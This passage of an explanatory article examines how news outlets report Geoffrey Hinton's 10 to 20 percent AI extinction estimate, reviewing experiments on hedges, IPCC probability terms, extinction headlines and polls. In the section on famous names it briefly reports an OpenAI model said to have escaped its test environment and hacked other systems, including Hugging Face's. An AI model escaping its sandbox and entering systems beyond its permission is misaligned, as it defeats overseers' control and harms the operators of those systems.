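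Claims about what scientists think can change opinion in other settings. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that messages about scientific consensus increased people's support for AI. The three pioneers, however, have no consensus on extinction.

### Do hedges put readers off?

Reporters who cut the words "wild guess" might say that expressing doubt makes an audience distrust the story. Experts and journalists have long assumed this, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*. In it, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles complains that "Estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes."

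*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". All participants then gave ratings out of seven.

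| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence of doubt | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the range and trusted the number about as much as before. A sentence expressing doubt lowered their trust in the number by a full point. It also slightly lowered their trust in the writers, but that drop did not reappear in the next three experiments.

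The researchers ran a field test in a live BBC News article on 15 October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions, which said unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those shown the range found the figure slightly more uncertain but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist no less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in the source.

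So the fear that a hedge will damage the newspaper or the scientist has little support. A frank sentence of doubt did lower trust in the number in all four online experiments, but it should do that when the number is a wild guess. Readers who trust "10 to 20 percent" less after learning that Hinton has nothing to base it on have understood him better than those who don't.

In the third experiment, which was written as a news story, a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number by about half a point, while a range around a central figure didn't. Newspapers print Hinton's range without a central figure. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make readers see the figure as more uncertain. CBS News cut a hedge when it wrote that Hinton "estimates" a 10 to 20 percent risk, and the verb probably did little to replace it.

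All these numbers, however, were measurements of something that already had a true value, such as the number of unemployed people. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future, which other psychologists have studied more and which people tend to dislike when they make decisions. The widest range in their experiments ran from 17,000 to 215,000, and nobody has tested how readers respond to one like Hinton's "more than 1% and less than 99%". The researchers also did not measure whether people clicked on the story or finished it, which may be an editor's main concern.

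### "Very unlikely"

A newspaper could print words instead of percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has done this for years with a fixed vocabulary. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma on the website SciDev.Net, "likely" means more than 66 percent, "unlikely" less than 33, and "very unlikely" less than 10.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what the IPCC's probability terms meant. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27 percent interpreted them as the IPCC does. People's interpretations tended to be too close to 50 percent, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the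 public took "very unlikely" to mean 41 percent on average.

By the IPCC's definitions, Hinton's public range makes extinction "unlikely". An editor who printed that word instead of the number might have left readers with a higher estimate than the headlines did. Other experiments have found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad, so the subject of extinction would probably have raised readers' estimates further. "Not inconceivable" and "a significant chance", which Hinton used in 2023, have no agreed meaning, so readers' interpretations of them may have varied even more.

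Printing the number next to the word helps only somewhat. When people saw both, the share who interpreted the terms correctly rose from 27 to 40 percent. Budescu advised an IPCC (2016) meeting in Oslo to put the range beside the word and to let authors narrow it where the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". Hinton's estimate might then be reported as "unlikely (10 to 20 percent, which he calls a wild guess)". Nobody has tested whether editors would keep the "wild guess" caveat.

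### Headlines about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent.

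People who had read the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently worry less about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction, but the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

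This is good evidence that frightening headlines move opinion a little, at least right after people read them. But the headlines did not vary a stated probability, so the results can't show whether "10 to 20 percent" frightens people more than "1 percent" or no number. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* came closer by asking people to estimate the probability of human extinction, as a percentage, before and after they saw a news item. However, it compared the effects of different news items, not of different reported probabilities.

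Hearing an hour of argument can apparently change people's estimates more than reading a headline. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

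The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. People chose from seven bands, so a few people moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" was enough to raise the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times. The survey had no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title. The most useful result for newspapers is how the changes differed with prior knowledge. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer the second time and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. Most people who see "10 to 20 percent" in a headline are presumably more like the first group than the second.

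Campaigners have mostly studied whether warnings lead people to act, rather than whether people believe them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about extinction did worst of the six themes, and those about jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a British trial of 3,467 adults by the research group Social Change Lab, in which environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act and human extinction scored 14.

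Famous names may not help much either. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in which people reacted continuously to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and far more people were persuaded. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain all of the difference, and people might trust Hinton more than three men who run AI companies.

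Researchers have done even less work on how the press handles the figures. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) classified news sentences by the kind of situation they describe, and found many more warnings and more mentions of unspecified "AI risks" after ChatGPT came out. That fits the drift from "takeover" to "doom" in this coverage, but the analysis didn't track percentages, time windows or hedges.

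### Worry in the polls

Americans were worried about AI before Hinton gave the press a number. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Kestin and Soares. Roose published Hinton's estimate of 10 percent that December. Bengio's estimate of 20 percent came out in July, but in Australia.

Later polls found plenty of worry about AI but don't show where it came from. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 US adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and found that most were concerned about how companies were developing AI. It is unclear whether worry about losing control of AI has grown. Trippenbach and colleagues put it at a steady 60 percent or so, citing among others a 2025 survey of five countries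 by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites a Seismic survey of five countries as evidence of a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The two sources may be quoting different questions. If the fall was real, it happened while Hinton's range was becoming famous, but that doesn't show that the range made anyone less worried.

People can worry about AI causing human extinction when a pollster raises the subject, yet rarely think about it otherwise. About 9 percent of British adults mention AI when asked, without prompting, to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, roughly as many as mention natural disasters.

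In September 2026, the 10 percent estimate reached a huge audience within a day or two, but most of that audience encountered it together with Coxon's resignation, the reactions of politicians and Hinton's appearance on *Newsnight*. A poll taken before and after that week could measure a change in worry, but it couldn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of those events.
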